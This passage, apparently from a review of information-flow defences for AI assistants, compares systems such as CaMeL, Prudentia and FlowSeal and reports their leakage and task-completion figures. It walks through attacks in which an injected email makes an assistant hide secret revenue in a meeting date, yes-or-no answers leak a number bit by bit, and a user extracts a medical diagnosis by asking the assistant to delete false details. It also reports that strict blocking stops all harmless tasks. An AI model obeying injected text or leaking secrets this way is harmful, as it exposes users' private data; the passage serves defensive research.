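Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which leaves out such cases. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the company's data that look the same to an outsider, written $d_1 =_L d_2$, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the operations that the agent carried out. The property requires

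$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

The same operations must therefore look the same to an outsider whatever the secret is. The condition doesn't cover the agent's choice of operations, which may depend on the secret. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover that choice, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would essentially ban every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

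SPA goes further than FIDES here. When a plan branches on a condition $p$, every step in both branches takes on the label of $p$ as well as the labels of its own data. Both the menu and the calendar would then carry the revenue's label, and SPA would reject the plan before it ran. But SPA stops when a step fails, so if the revenue caused an error before a planned message to Bob, he could still learn something from the message's absence. Costa and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee, as do Kravchenko and colleagues.

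### The hidden date

Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL would not stop the email that makes Alice's assistant hide the revenue in a proposed meeting date. They are right about CaMeL's fixed plan if it already includes searching Alice's files and replying to Bob, because Alice wanted each of those steps and the email compromises only the date.

However, CaMeL also records who may receive each value. The quarantined model chose the date after reading the budget review and Bob's email, so only Alice may receive it. If the mail tool's policy compares recipients with this record, it blocks the reply even though 7 May looks innocent, because the check never examines the text.

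The outcome therefore depends on the mail policy, and a sensible-looking policy can fail. Kolluri and colleagues let a sending tool run if either the decision to call it was trusted or every recipient may read the contents. Alice's request to answer Bob is trusted, and with the email hidden in a variable, the decision to send stays trusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. A company that combined these two choices would send Bob the date. Requiring both a trusted decision and recipients who may read the contents would stop this, but it would also block a genuine date whenever the assistant had consulted the review.

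### Permission to release

Labels sometimes have to be loosened, for example so that a company can publish its annual results. Declassification does this by letting more people read the data, and endorsement does it by raising the data's trust level. Kolluri and colleagues included endorsement in Prudentia but left out general declassification, because whether a release is appropriate usually depends on the recipient and the occasion. They ask for approval of the particular call instead. Approval in APPA similarly covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so sending another email needs a new approval.

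Fixed formats are a riskier way to release information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but 24 such answers can reveal any revenue below $10 million to the exact dollar, so a policy that accepts each answer separately also needs a limit on the total. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a compromised branch can also return a false value that fits the format.

In FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues leave the decision to a second model. They designed the system to stop people who extract secrets through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. In their running example, Jane's assistant knows Mark's medical diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. Emily shares a page of true and invented details about Mark and asks the assistant to delete whatever doesn't match its records, which leaves the true ones. This attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the defence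 relied on instructions in the prompt.

FlowSeal intercepts every attempt by the assistant to write or share something, regardless of the assistant's reasoning. If the recipient isn't already approved, an isolated model receives the protected records and the proposed text, and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". This cut the leakage from Emily's attack to 2.3%. Shim and colleagues prove that a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if this model makes a mistake.

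They also measured how much the results depend on that judgement, using an attack in which the assistant is asked to fill in its part of a shared document. With the checking model, 0.5% of sensitive items leaked and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. When they replaced the model with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the assistant completed no harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed unknown recipients, 24.9% of sensitive items leaked.

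The harmless tasks required no protected information. In a separate test, the owner of the data would consent to its release if asked. FlowSeal's assistant delivered the information in 32.7% of these cases, compared with 61% to 86% for four defences without labels, largely because it asked for consent less often.
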